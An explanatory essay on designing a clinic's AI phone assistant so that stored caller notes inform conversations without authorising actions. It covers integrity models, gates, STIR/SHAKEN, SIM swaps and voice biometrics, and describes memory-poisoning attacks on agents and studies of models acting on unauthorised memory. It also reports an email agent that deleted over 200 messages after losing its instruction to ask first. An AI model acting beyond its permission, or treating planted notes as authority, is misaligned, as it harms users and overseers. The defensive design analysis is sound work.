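Such a log holds pieces of what callers said, so it is less private than a counter, which needs only a patient's record number, a total and a time. The clinic can still keep both away from the model that talks to callers. But with either one, Anna has to explain her sore knee again on Thursday.

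## The case for notes that inform but do not authorise

As a middle option, the clinic can let the model read its notes but keep them out of any decision about what a caller may do. When Anna calls on Thursday, the assistant can speak her preferred language and pick up where Monday's call ended, so she doesn't have to explain her knee again, as she would if the model couldn't see the notes at all. She still needs her passcode to get her test results, just as a first-time caller would.

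A note can be accurate and still be a bad reason to permit something. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives the example of a web page stating that a product has approval. An accurate record of that statement becomes harmful when an AI agent turns it into its own user's policy. The woman posing as Anna planted a note about the front desk, and the clinic can likewise keep it as long as nothing treats it as a checked passcode.

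### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. Kenneth Biba, in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, asked how to stop unreliable data from corrupting a program that people depend on. The report gives every program and file an integrity level and compares several rules:

- **Strict integrity:** a program can't read anything below its own level.
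- **Low-water mark:** a program can read such data, but its own level then drops to match, and it can no longer change anything above that level.
- **Ring:** a program can read anything and keep its level, but it has to check for itself whether what it reads is sound.

If stored notes have a low integrity level, an assistant that treats every caller as new follows strict integrity. Under the low-water mark rule, an assistant that had read Anna's notes could take a message but couldn't release her results for the rest of the call. Biba found this rule "rather disagreeable" because a program can block its own work by reading the wrong file and can recover only by restarting. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in FIDES, a security design for AI agents, where an agent can read untrusted material in full but then loses some freedom to act.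 Under the ring rule, the assistant would read the notes and keep all its powers, but it would have to judge which notes to believe.

In the middle view, the assistant's model reads the notes and has a low integrity level, while a separate gate that never reads them decides which actions go ahead.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives an exact way to say that the notes have no effect on the gate. It calls one group of users "noninterfering" with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second sees. The test is to take any history of commands, delete the first group's commands, replay the rest and check whether the second group still sees the same thing. At the clinic, this would mean deleting all earlier calls and replaying today's. If the gate makes the same decisions whatever was in the deleted calls, earlier callers don't interfere with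 it.

Taken literally, that is too strict, because a passcode change Anna made last month should count today. Goguen and Meseguer allow for such exceptions by attaching conditions, and one of their examples is a user who may pass a permission to someone else. The clinic's condition could be that an earlier call affects the gate only if the caller gave the required proof and then made a change the clinic allows. Their approach leaves out authentication, so it can show that the notes don't affect the gate but not that the person with the passcode is Anna. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI agents. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one fixed type of agent loop.

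Even a gate that never reads the notes can approve the wrong action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Only the compiler had permission to change that file, but it couldn't separate its own authority from the user's. Hardy's solution is a "capability", a single object that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it.

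The clinic's assistant is in a similar position, because it can open every patient's record. Suppose Anna's son gives his own passcode, and a note reading "son handles calls for patient" leads the model to request Anna's results. A gate that checks only for a valid passcode would let the request through. The passcode, not the model, should therefore determine which patient's record is opened. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in its test of utility-billing assistants. Once a caller passes verification, the tools use the verified account, not an account number supplied by the model. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires more generally that every action trace back to an authenticated user's instruction, and that the data used to fill in the details respect limits based on where it came from.

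### When a guarantee survives

To derive the condition for keeping a security guarantee, let the gate be a function G(*a*, *e*, *n*), where *a* is the requested action (including the patient it concerns), *e* is the evidence from the current call, and *n* is the notes. G is 1 if the gate allows the action and 0 if it refuses.

The clinic's promise about test results means that G(*a*, *e*, *n*) = 0 whenever *a* is reading out a patient's results and *e* lacks that patient's passcode. Suppose the clinic has already shown this for an assistant without notes, so G(*a*, *e*, ∅) = 0 in all such cases.

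If the gate ignores the notes, then G(*a*, *e*, *n*) = G(*a*, *e*, ∅) for every *n*. The right-hand side is 0 whenever the passcode is missing, so the left-hand side is too. Even an attacker who wrote the notes could not use them to get past the gate.

The guarantee also holds if notes can only tighten the gate, meaning that G(*a*, *e*, *n*) ≤ G(*a*, *e*, ∅). A fraud warning can make the gate refuse a caller it would otherwise have accepted, but no note can make it accept a caller it would otherwise have refused.

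The guarantee could still hold if notes relaxed some rules for callers who have given the passcode, for example by letting Anna hear results outside office hours. But the clinic would then have to examine each relaxation separately, which is much harder than checking that notes never relax any rule.

The derivation assumes that the evidence doesn't depend on the notes, but this assumption can fail in two ways. If a model fills in a field called "passcode checked", a misleading note could cause it to enter "yes". Ordinary code should therefore compare the digits and set the field. The notes could also contain the passcode itself, if Anna said it aloud on Monday and the summary included it. The assistant might then reveal it to an impostor, who could use it to pass the check. Having callers type the passcode on the keypad and keeping it out of the transcript prevents this.

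Tightening preserves this guarantee but not necessarily others. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* distinguishes safety properties, which require that a system not do some undesirable thing, from subtler security properties, which developers can lose while refining a design. The guarantee about results is a safety property, but secrecy about the notes is not, because a caller who meets unusual resistance can infer that the record contains a warning.

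A promise that depends on a note is also only as reliable as the note. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, mention an email agent whose owner had told it to ask before acting. In February 2026 the agent lost that instruction when software condensed its context, and it deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review. If Anna asks the clinic never to give her results by phone, staff should record this in a field that the gate reads, because a summary might drop it.

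### Code can enforce the condition, but a model needs testing

When the gate is ordinary code, an engineer can list its inputs and confirm that the notes aren't among them. According to MITRE's report, the gate must also check every access, be impossible for outsiders to alter, and provably follow the policy. At the clinic, checking every access rules out a second tool that fetches results without going through the gate. *APPA* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents, so the model can affect how useful the system is but "cannot manufacture authorization".

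Two tests by Meyer and colleagues show why it matters what information the model receives. In their bank test, the model could look up the account itself, and the only safeguard was an instruction to read nothing back until the caller's answers matched. Agents in that test often revealed which detail was wrong. In the later utility test, the verification tool returns only whether the details match and how many attempts remain, so the model can invent an answer but can't reveal the real one. The tools also block all account access until verification succeeds.

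Across fourteen voice systems, the agents followed the access rule on 99.0% of the utility calls. The tests differ in too many other ways to compare directly, and an agent could follow the rule without ever verifying anyone. Even with the rule enforced in code, the agents made the right account changes on only 54.8% of calls.

When the model itself decides, the notes are in its context and can influence its answer. The clinic can instruct it to disregard them, but only tests can show how often it does so. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with pairs of cases that shared the same stored fact and the same later task. The user had stated the fact in one case, which made the action legitimate, while in the other it came from a source without that authority, such as a third-party report.

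| What the model saw | Forbidden actions taken | Legitimate actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The fact, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The fact, with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The fact, with its source in words and a correct label for its authority | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models acted on the fact about equally often in both cases. The general warning made them act less often but didn't help them tell the two cases apart. Labels worked far better, though one model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took the forbidden action 13.4% of the time. A clinic that relied on labels would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

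A more obedient model would not solve the problem if the notes are wrong. Cerruti and colleagues had seven models keep notes on who could approve purchases, system changes and trades. Two other models, which had made no mistakes when given correct notes, then used the seven models' notes to decide on requests. Although nobody was attacking the system, the notes wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of the unauthorised requests. When the notes contained this error, the deciding models went ahead in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the notes, they went ahead in only one of 390 trials.

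Even true information about identity can mislead a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) studied AI agents that see the displayed identities of others. Proving that those identities were genuine increased harm in every software framework tested, because it made the identities more credible. The finding concerns identities inside agent systems, so it may not apply to phone calls. Still, it is a reason to send Telnyx's "verified number" field to the clinic's code and keep it out of the model's context.

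### How much proof each action needs

Asking for a passcode before every action would protect the clinic but annoy its patients. For some actions, it may be enough to check that the caller's number matches the one on a patient's record. The caller's number comes from the current call, and if staff entered the number on file when the patient registered, the check doesn't rely on caller notes.

Whether to accept a match depends on *q*, the share of impostors among matched callers who ask for a given action. Let *b* be the benefit of not asking a genuine caller for more proof, and *L* the loss from accepting an impostor. The average gain per call from accepting the match is (1 − *q*)*b* − *qL*, which is positive only when *q* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*).

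Suppose *b* is $0.50. An entire call cost between $0.05 and $0.63 in the utility test, so the assistant's running cost accounts for little of *b*, and most of it has to come from the effect on callers. At $24 an hour, 25 seconds of Anna's time is worth about 17 cents. If asking for proof also turns away 3% of genuine callers, at a cost of $11 each, that adds the other 33 cents.

The losses in the next table are also assumptions, and a clinic should replace them with its own.

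| Action | Loss per impostor | Accept a match if impostors are below | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a message | $1 | 33% | None |
| Put a call through to reception | $5 | 9% | Matching number at most |
| Move an appointment | $100 | 1 in 200 | Passcode, or a way to undo the change |
| Read out a test result | $2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Passcode |

The limit applies to the share of impostors among callers who request a particular action. Suppose one in 10,000 calls from recognised numbers comes from an impostor, and one in 20 of all those calls is about results. If impostors always ask for results, they make one in 500 of those requests. That is eight times the limit for results, even though their share of all calls is below it. Dropping the check would also attract more impostors, so a low share measured while the check is in place doesn't show that the clinic can remove it.

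The clinic is unlikely to have enough evidence to accept a match when a caller asks for results anyway. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 4,000 requests come from impostors, it would need about 12,000 requests with no impostors. If it gets 60 calls a day from known callers and one in 20 asks for results, collecting that many requests would take 16 years, and staff would have to be sure of spotting every impostor. To show that the rate is below the 9% limit, 32 calls with no impostors would be enough.

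The clinic therefore needs a step-up check for results. This is an extra proof of identity that the assistant demands only when a caller asks for something sensitive. Anna can chat, leave a message and ask about opening hours without it. When she asks for her results, the code requests her passcode and withholds the results until she gives it.

Moving an appointment is a less clear-cut case, because the clinic could reduce the loss instead of demanding more proof. It could text the number on file after each change and hold the old slot for an hour. If this cut the loss from $100 to $10, the limit would rise to nearly 5%.

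*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that every agent consider asking users to confirm sensitive actions. On a phone line, asking "Are you sure?" doesn't verify the caller, because an impostor will also say yes. The confirmation has to include proof of identity, and it should cover only the action that Anna approved. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes a suitable approval as part of a tested system that keeps untrusted memories from authorising actions. Each approval works once and specifies the tool, the exact value and the time. At the clinic, if Anna approved moving her appointment to 21 March and the model then requested 28 March, the request wouldn't match the approval and the code would refuse it.

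Other designs also grade actions by risk. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) prompts a second model to review each step, approving searches for a customer's ID but rejecting database changes until the customer's identity is confirmed. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) puts the decision in ordinary code, which compares the risk of the action with the authority of the memory behind it. If several memories could be behind an action, the code uses the authority of the least trusted one. The second arrangement suits the clinic better, because a caller can't change the code's rules by persuasion.

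### Putting a call through is a privilege

The $5 loss for a misdirected call covers only the few minutes of a receptionist's time that an impostor wastes. But the receptionist can open patients' records, and may assume that the assistant has already checked anyone it puts through. If 1% of impostors who got through talked a member of staff into reading out a result, the average loss per impostor would rise from $5 to $25, and the break-even share would fall from 9% to about 2%.

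A serious objection to letting notes steer calls is that a note that sends a caller to the knee surgeon gives that caller something a stranger can't get. The clinic can deal with this by separating destinations anyone can reach from those with restricted access. If anyone can reach reception, a note that sends Anna there gives her no extra access. But the gate should require proof or a referral in the appointment system before connecting her to the surgeon's direct line.

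Staff also need to know what the assistant has checked. They may skip their own questions if the message reads "Anna Berg, returning caller", but can see that they still have to ask if it reads "number matches Anna Berg, passcode not given". With the second message and a rule that staff ask for the passcode themselves, the loss should return to around $5.

### Saying a note aloud is an action

If the assistant opens with "Hello, Anna, how is the knee?", whoever is holding the phone learns that Anna is a patient with a bad knee, even though no tool has run and the gate has approved nothing. The guarantee does not cover what the assistant says if the gate controls only tools.

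Code can't easily judge every sentence before the assistant says it, but it can control what information the model receives. The action *a* then becomes "load Anna's health notes into the context", which the gate allows only with her passcode. Until the caller gives the passcode, the model receives only details that would do little harm if a stranger heard them, such as Anna's preferred language.

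Telnyx runs its lookup before the caller can prove anything, so a clinic that used it would have to load only harmless details at first and fetch the rest with a separate tool after the passcode check.

The middle view also becomes less attractive, because Anna has to pass a step-up check before the assistant can use its notes about her knee. For a quick question, she might prefer to explain herself again. The notes save her the most time on longer calls, where entering a passcode takes a few seconds and avoids several minutes of explanation.

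### Blocking the victim

An attacker who can't use the notes to gain access can still use them to get a real patient refused. Suppose a man calls using Anna's number and threatens the receptionist. The assistant adds a warning to her record, and when she rings the next day it refuses to put her through. The guarantee holds, because the notes have only restricted access and nobody has heard her results, but the clinic has turned away a patient for something she didn't do.

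Tightening can also cause problems without an attacker. Cerruti and colleagues had models update their notes from a log of the system's own decisions. After three rounds, the system carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer legitimate requests than a comparison system that received neutral updates. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

The remedy is to limit how far notes can tighten. The clinic can add a minimum, F(*a*, *e*), which equals 1 when the caller has given full proof, and require that

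F(*a*, *e*) ≤ G(*a*, *e*, *n*) ≤ G(*a*, *e*, ∅).

The upper limit protects the clinic from impostors, and the lower limit keeps Anna from being blocked. With both in place, notes can affect only callers who haven't given full proof. They can't affect access to test results, which depends only on the passcode. Transfers to reception are normally open to everyone, but a warning can mean that callers from Anna's number must give her passcode first. The man can't give it, so the assistant takes a message from him, while his threats delay Anna only by the few seconds she needs to give the passcode.

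The warning should also describe only what the clinic knows, so it should say "Unverified caller using this number made threats" rather than "Anna Berg made threats", which is a guess. If Anna gives her passcode and then threatens someone herself, a manager can decide whether to restrict her calls and record that decision outside the notes.

The assistant still can't distinguish a patient who has forgotten their passcode from the attacker, and a patient whose record is locked after three failed requests can't hear results even with the right passcode. In the utility test, Meyer and colleagues also locked verification after three failures but still allowed transfer to a human. The clinic could do the same, with staff calling back on the number on file. How often patients need this help will depend on how easily someone else can call using their number.

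## What a phone number proves about a caller

An impostor who wants the clinic's assistant to recognise her as Anna has to call from Anna's number, or appear to. She could make her own call display that number, borrow Anna's phone, or take over the number through Anna's phone company. US phone companies have a system for detecting false numbers, but it can't detect a borrowed phone or a number that has been transferred to someone else.

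### Why the displayed number can be false

The number on the screen comes from the caller's side of the call. When internet-calling software sets up a call, it sends a message with one number to ring and another to display. The network needs the number to ring, but it can deliver the call with any display number, and for decades phone companies mostly passed that number along unchecked. A business that runs its own phone system can often change the display number, but mobile users normally can't, because their phone company fills it in.

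Phone companies can't block every call that displays a number other than the one it was made from, because many of these calls are legitimate. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), mentions businesses that display their main number on outgoing calls. If a nurse at the clinic calls Anna from a desk phone, Anna should see the clinic number she knows. Spoofing uses the same feature to deceive. Anna's relatives, colleagues and former partners all know her number, so any of them could display it on a call to the clinic.

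### How phone companies sign calls

Under STIR/SHAKEN, the American technical standards for detecting false numbers, the phone company that originates a call signs a statement about the caller's number.

When Anna calls the clinic, her phone company creates a small block of data called a token. It contains her number, the clinic's number, the time, the company's identity and an attestation level of A, B or C. The company signs the token with a secret key and adds it to the message that sets up the call, along with the address of a certificate. The signature only makes changes to the token detectable, so any company that carries the call can read it, although the FCC describes it as encrypted.

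The clinic's phone company downloads the certificate and checks the signature using the public key inside, which matches the secret key. It also checks that an approved authority issued the certificate and that the numbers and time in the token match the call. If somebody changed the displayed number along the way, or copied the token from one of Anna's earlier calls, the check fails.

To get a certificate, a phone company must obtain a code from iconectiv, the system's administrator, and present it to one of 11 approved certification authorities. Certificates expire, so the company has to repeat this process, and a governing body can revoke the code of a company that misuses it. A valid signature is therefore good evidence of which company signed the call, but the attestation level is that company's own account of what it knows about the caller.

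| Level | What the signing company asserts | What this means if the call displays Anna's number |
|---|---|---|
| A | It started the call, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | The customer has the right to use Anna's number |
| B | It started the call and can identify its customer, but has not verified the link to the number | The company knows its customer, but the number could be false |
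| C | It has no relationship with whoever started the call, for example because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B | The company can't vouch for the customer or the number |

At level A, the company vouches for its customer's right to use the number. The customer is whoever holds the account, which may be a parent paying for a family's phones or a firm with 200 employees. The company doesn't know who is speaking. If Anna's son picks up her phone and calls the clinic, his call correctly gets level A, just as hers would.

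The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that STIR/SHAKEN does not let call recipients "know who is calling". The FCC proposed ensuring that they also get a verified caller name. For the clinic, this would identify the account behind a call, which might not belong to the speaker.

The company's claim about the number can also be wrong. The technical standard lets each company decide what gives a customer a legitimate right to a number. In the best-known failure, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an imitation of then-President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on a general assurance from its customer that the customer would use only numbers it was entitled to use.

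### How many calls carry a signature

Published figures on STIR/SHAKEN come mostly from companies that sell call authentication or robocall blocking. These companies have a commercial interest in showing that unauthenticated calls and robocalls are still a problem, but they also see far more calls than most researchers can.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its software. In that month 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus had recorded, and 33.8% arrived with level A. Another 5.7% had level B and 8.0% had level C. (The three levels add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference.)

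Whether a call arrives signed depends heavily on the phone companies involved. Transaction Network Services, or TNS (2026), which sells call analytics, found that 85% of calls between the seven largest US carriers arrived signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of calls between smaller carriers. Of the signed calls between the largest carriers, 93% had level A, or about 79% of all calls between them. In its July update, TNS (2026) reported similar figures, about 85% for the largest carriers and 20% for the rest.

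Older equipment is one reason for the gap. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, and many small carriers still use older switches. These switches strip the signature from any call that passes through them, even if Anna's phone company signed it correctly.

### How much level A adds to a matching number

A useful signal should appear often on genuine calls and rarely on spoofed ones. TNS reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carry level A. If 34% of genuine calls carry it, roughly the TransNexus figure, level A is twice as common on genuine calls. If 79% do, the figure for large carriers, it is between four and five times as common.

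Level A is weak evidence for a clinic deciding whether to release test results. Suppose one in 500 requests for results from recognised numbers comes from someone spoofing the number. Among requests with level A, the share would fall to between about one in 1,000 and one in 2,300. That is still above one in 4,000, the highest share at which the clinic could accept a matching number without a passcode.

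The calculation combines figures from different samples, and other counts are less favourable. The American Bankers Association found that more than half of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers had level A or B. This is consistent with the 17% figure, because a company that assigns level B hasn't vouched for the number. The call-identification company Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had level A, but a call can be illegal without being spoofed.

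TNS's own figures are also hard to reconcile. It told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, such as unassigned numbers, while other carriers gave it to 57%. Its 2026 report gives an overall figure of about 1.6% for invalid numbers and doesn't explain the fall. The ratio of two to five is therefore best read as a rough guide.

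Level A is somewhat associated with honest calling. According to TransNexus, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with level A in August, compared with 7.8% of calls with level C. But these averages are a poor guide to the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose a careless phone company. In TransNexus's ranking, the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed.

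Some of those level A signatures may have been correct, because robocallers can rent numbers legitimately. Fraudsters also use SIM boxes, devices that send calls through many mobile SIM cards. TNS warns that these calls can get level A because they start inside a carrier's trusted network. A fraudster with a SIM box has a working number of their own, which won't match Anna's record but won't be on the clinic's list of abusers either.

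Phones can make level A look more reassuring than it is. The American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal (2026) explains that calls with level A can qualify for a mark, such as a green tick, on the recipient's screen. A receptionist who sees a tick beside Anna's number may assume that Anna is on the line.

### Recognising only level A calls

Suppose the clinic looks up a caller's notes only if the call has a valid level A, which is the condition for Telnyx's "verified" flag. On the hypothetical day with 60 known callers, how many of them the clinic recognises depends on how many of their calls carry level A. The last column again assumes that screening wrongly turns away 3% of genuine callers and that the clinic opens 250 days a year.

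| Assumption about known callers | Recognised each day | Treated as strangers | Wrongly turned away each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% of calls have level A (large carriers, 2025) | 47 | 13 | About 100 |
| 33.8% have level A (TransNexus, August 2026) | 20 | 40 | About 300 |
| 20% arrive signed, all with level A (smaller carriers) | 12 | 48 | About 360 |

If the TransNexus figure applies, the clinic loses two thirds of the benefit of memory, and the loss mostly affects the same patients each time. The assistant will probably never greet a patient by name if her calls pass through an old switch, but it will nearly always recognize a patient who uses a large carrier. It may also fail to recognize Anna when she calls from abroad, because a US company that brings in a foreign call should give it no more than level C.

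The result also depends on the clinic's own phone service. If the last part of a call's route uses old equipment, the signature is lost and the assistant recognises nobody. The clinic should therefore record the attestation level of every incoming call for a few weeks before it adopts the rule.

For low-risk requests, the rule does more harm than good. Suppose one in 10,000 calls from recognised numbers is spoofed. Among the calls without level A, the spoofed share would be between about one in 8,000 and one in 2,500, far below the 9% limit for putting a call through to reception. Even if spoofing were a hundred times as common, that share would stay below 4%. Requests for test results need a passcode whatever the signature, so the rule doesn't help with those either.

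Level A could bring requests to move an appointment within the limit of one impostor in 200. If one request in 100 came from an impostor, level A would reduce the share to between about one in 200 and one in 460. The clinic might then accept a matching number with level A and ask everyone else for a passcode. But an attacker who found a careless phone company could pass this check every time, so the clinic would still want a way to undo appointment changes.

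The clinic can learn more from attestation levels by comparing a call with the same patient's earlier ones. Suppose Anna has called 20 times, each time with level A, and a call from her number then arrives unsigned. If her phone service hasn't changed, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of her genuine calls lack level A. By TNS's figures, 83% of spoofed calls lack it. The missing signature is at least six times as likely on a spoofed call as on one of hers. For a patient with no call history, it is only about 1.25 times as likely, based on the TransNexus average.

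Memory strengthens the defence here because the code can compare a call with Anna's earlier ones. If her calls are usually signed and this one isn't, the code can ask for her passcode, even for requests that a matching number would normally cover. When judging what is usual, it should count only past calls in which she gave the passcode. Otherwise an attacker could spoof her number on several harmless calls until unsigned calls looked normal.

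### What regulators have changed

The FCC's May 2026 proposal would set minimum standards for each attestation level. To give a call level A, a company would have to meet the FCC's rules on knowing its customers and verify the customer's link to the number in an approved way. It could show that it had assigned the number itself or, if the number came from another company, rely on that company's certificate confirming the right to use it. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, like the one Lingo accepted, would not be enough.

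The proposal would also ban phone companies from deliberately giving a call a higher or lower level than it deserves, and from selling better levels. A company might give its calls too low a level to reduce scrutiny of them. If an honest patient's call gets too low a level, the clinic can fail to recognise her.

The FCC first calls unclear rules the "primary cause" of companies assigning the wrong levels, then calls dishonest companies the "main driver". Clearer rules would help a careful company whose customer got a number from somebody else, but would do less about companies that knowingly sign false statements. The FCC hopes to deal with the latter by making phone companies investigate those that send them calls and by tightening control over certificates.

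As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the attestation standards. In November it adopted different rules, which restrict who can get phone numbers. According to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*, internet-calling companies will need new national-security certifications to get direct access to US numbers. Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, reports that the FCC also barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access. These measures may reduce the supply of numbers to robocallers, but they don't change what a company must check before it gives a call level A.

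A related plan would require phone companies to collect more information about their customers, including a government ID number. This could make impostors easier to trace. Bode (2026) reports that 16 groups have objected on privacy grounds, partly because the plan would make it harder to own a phone anonymously.

In February 2024 Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, decided not to introduce a system for signing calls for the time being. Instead, its guidance tells phone companies to block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number, because few genuine calls do. This can stop a foreign call centre from posing as a local business, but it doesn't stop a caller in Britain from displaying a neighbour's number. A British clinic also gets no attestation level to use in its own rules, so it has even more reason to use the number only to find a record.

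### Genuine numbers, different people

A correct number can still lead the assistant to the wrong person. Beside stores one name per number, which fails when people share a family landline or an office's main number, and no software could tell those callers apart by number alone. The clinic can keep a list of everyone registered under each number and ask who is calling. It should let the caller give a name rather than read out the list, because reading it out would tell a stranger who the clinic's patients are.

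Phone numbers also pass from one person to another. In the United States, a phone company must wait at least 45 days after permanently disconnecting a number before reassigning it. In 2021 Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 259 numbers that two large US carriers were offering to new customers and found that 171 were still linked to existing accounts at popular websites. They also monitored 200 recycled numbers for a week, and 19 received sensitive calls or messages meant for previous owners.

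The study is several years old and covered website accounts and misdirected messages, not phone assistants, but a clinic's records go out of date in the same way. If Anna gives up her number and forgets to tell the clinic, the assistant can greet the number's next owner as Anna when they call to book a first appointment. The new owner hasn't spoofed the number, and the call is correctly marked level A.

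The clinic can use the 45-day wait to decide how long to recognise a number. If Anna calls from her number and gives her passcode on 1 March, the rules don't allow the phone company to disconnect the number and give it to a stranger before 15 April. The clinic can recognise the number until then and ask for the passcode again on her first call after that date. A patient who rings every few weeks would seldom notice, but one who rings twice a year would have to confirm her identity each time. The clinic could accept a longer period for patients who call rarely if it uses the number only to greet them in the right language.

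The FCC also runs a database of disconnected numbers. A business enters a number and the date it last knew the number belonged to the right person. It then learns whether a phone company has permanently disconnected the number since that date. The clinic could check this before it calls or texts a patient it hasn't heard from for a year. Neither the database nor the 45-day wait would reveal that Anna had given her phone to her son, because the number would never have been disconnected.

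In a SIM swap, an attacker takes over someone else's number. Someone posing as Anna tells her phone company that she has lost her phone and asks it to move her number to a new SIM card. If the company agrees, Anna's phone loses service, and her calls and texts go to the attacker. A Princeton team reported in 2020 that all five US prepaid carriers it tested used identity checks that an attacker could defeat. In 2023, the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile companies to verify customers securely before moving a number.

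STIR/SHAKEN gives no protection after a SIM swap. The attacker calls from Anna's real number, through her own phone company, and the company gives the call level A because its records link the number to her account. Comparing the call with Anna's past calls doesn't reveal anything unusual either. Some phone companies let businesses check when a number last moved to a new SIM card, and a move in the past few days would be a good reason to ask for more proof. The usual explanation is that Anna has just bought a new phone, so the clinic shouldn't treat the move as evidence of fraud.

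### Calling the patient back

Spoofing changes the number a call displays, but it doesn't change where the network sends calls to that number, so a clinic can check a caller by calling back. Suppose a caller displays Anna's number and asks to cancel her appointment. The clinic hangs up and calls the number on Anna's record. If the caller was spoofing, Anna's phone rings, and she can tell the clinic that she never called before it cancels the appointment.

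If the clinic calls back the number it already has on file for Anna, whoever answers must have her phone or control her number. Calling a number that the caller has just supplied doesn't establish this, because an impostor can say she is at work and give the number of any phone she can answer. Texting a code to the new number has the same weakness.

Memory can blur this distinction. Suppose an impostor tells the assistant on Monday that Anna has a new number, and the assistant saves it in her notes. When Anna asks for a callback on Thursday, the assistant finds the new number "on file". The clinic should call back only on a number that Anna gave when she registered or changed after proving her identity. When someone changes the number, the clinic can text the old one and wait a few days before relying on the new one. A patient who has lost her phone and can't wait could make the change in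 person.

Texting a code to the number on file also tests possession, but Anna can give the code away. An impostor on the phone with the clinic could call Anna on a second phone, pretend to be a receptionist and ask her to read out the code. A callback makes this harder because it puts the clinic in direct contact with Anna. The impostor could still warn her that the clinic is about to call and ask her to agree to whatever it suggests. Staff should therefore ask Anna what she wants done, because a confused patient may say yes if asked whether she requested a cancellation.

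Callbacks take staff time and may reach voicemail, so they suit unusual cases, such as a locked record, better than routine ones. Staff should lift the lock only if the patient confirms that she was trying to get through, and she should then still have to give her passcode. If she has forgotten it, the clinic can issue a new one in person.

If staff released results after a callback alone, the clinic could no longer guarantee that a caller needs the patient's passcode, because control of her phone would also be enough. Anna's son could hear her results by answering the landline, and an attacker could get them by persuading the phone company to move her number.

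## What a voice proves about a caller

If Anna's son borrows her phone, or a fraudster takes over her number, the clinic sees the right number and often a level A signature too. Software may still detect a difference that the phone network can't, by comparing the caller's voice with a voiceprint, a numerical summary of Anna's voice. But an impostor can now copy her voice from a few minutes of her speech, so a match is much weaker evidence than it used to be, while a mismatch remains more useful.

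### How software compares voices

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) divides voice authentication into three stages. Developers first train a neural network on recordings of many people so that it turns recordings of the same speaker into similar vectors (lists of numbers). Anna then enrols by speaking a few samples, which the software uses to make and store a reference vector, called her voiceprint. When someone later claims to be Anna, the software makes a vector from the new speech and scores how similar it is to her voiceprint.

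A common score is cosine similarity. For a stored vector *u* and a new vector *v*, it is

*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Two recordings of Anna never score exactly 1, because her voice, her phone and the noise around her all vary. The operator therefore sets a threshold and accepts any score above it. Amazon's voice service took a threshold from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. A low threshold lets in more strangers (false accepts), while a high one turns away more genuine callers (false rejects). In a 2021 test described in Biometric Update's *Third-party test shows ID R&D leap forward in voice biometrics accuracy*, one company's software falsely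 accepted 0.01% of strangers and falsely rejected 5% of genuine users. That test was for unlocking devices, and phone calls are often noisier.

NIST's *SP 800-63B-4*, the July 2025 edition of its authentication guidelines, sets similar targets for biometrics, with at most one false match in 10,000 and preferably fewer than 5% false rejections, but it forbids comparison by voice. The 1-in-10,000 rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own voice or face, and not people who try to imitate the user. NIST also points out that biometric traits aren't secrets. The guidelines are for US government services, so a private clinic needn't follow them, but it faces the same risk of imitation.

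Some banks compare recordings of the caller saying a set phrase. According to HSBC's *Voice ID*, customers enrol by saying "My voice is my password" up to five times. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* describes a system that compares whatever the caller says. An attacker can record a set phrase and play it back, a trick Kamel and colleagues trace to the 1990s. Asking for a random phrase would defeat a simple recording but not a program that can say anything in Anna's voice.

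### Checking one voice or searching them all

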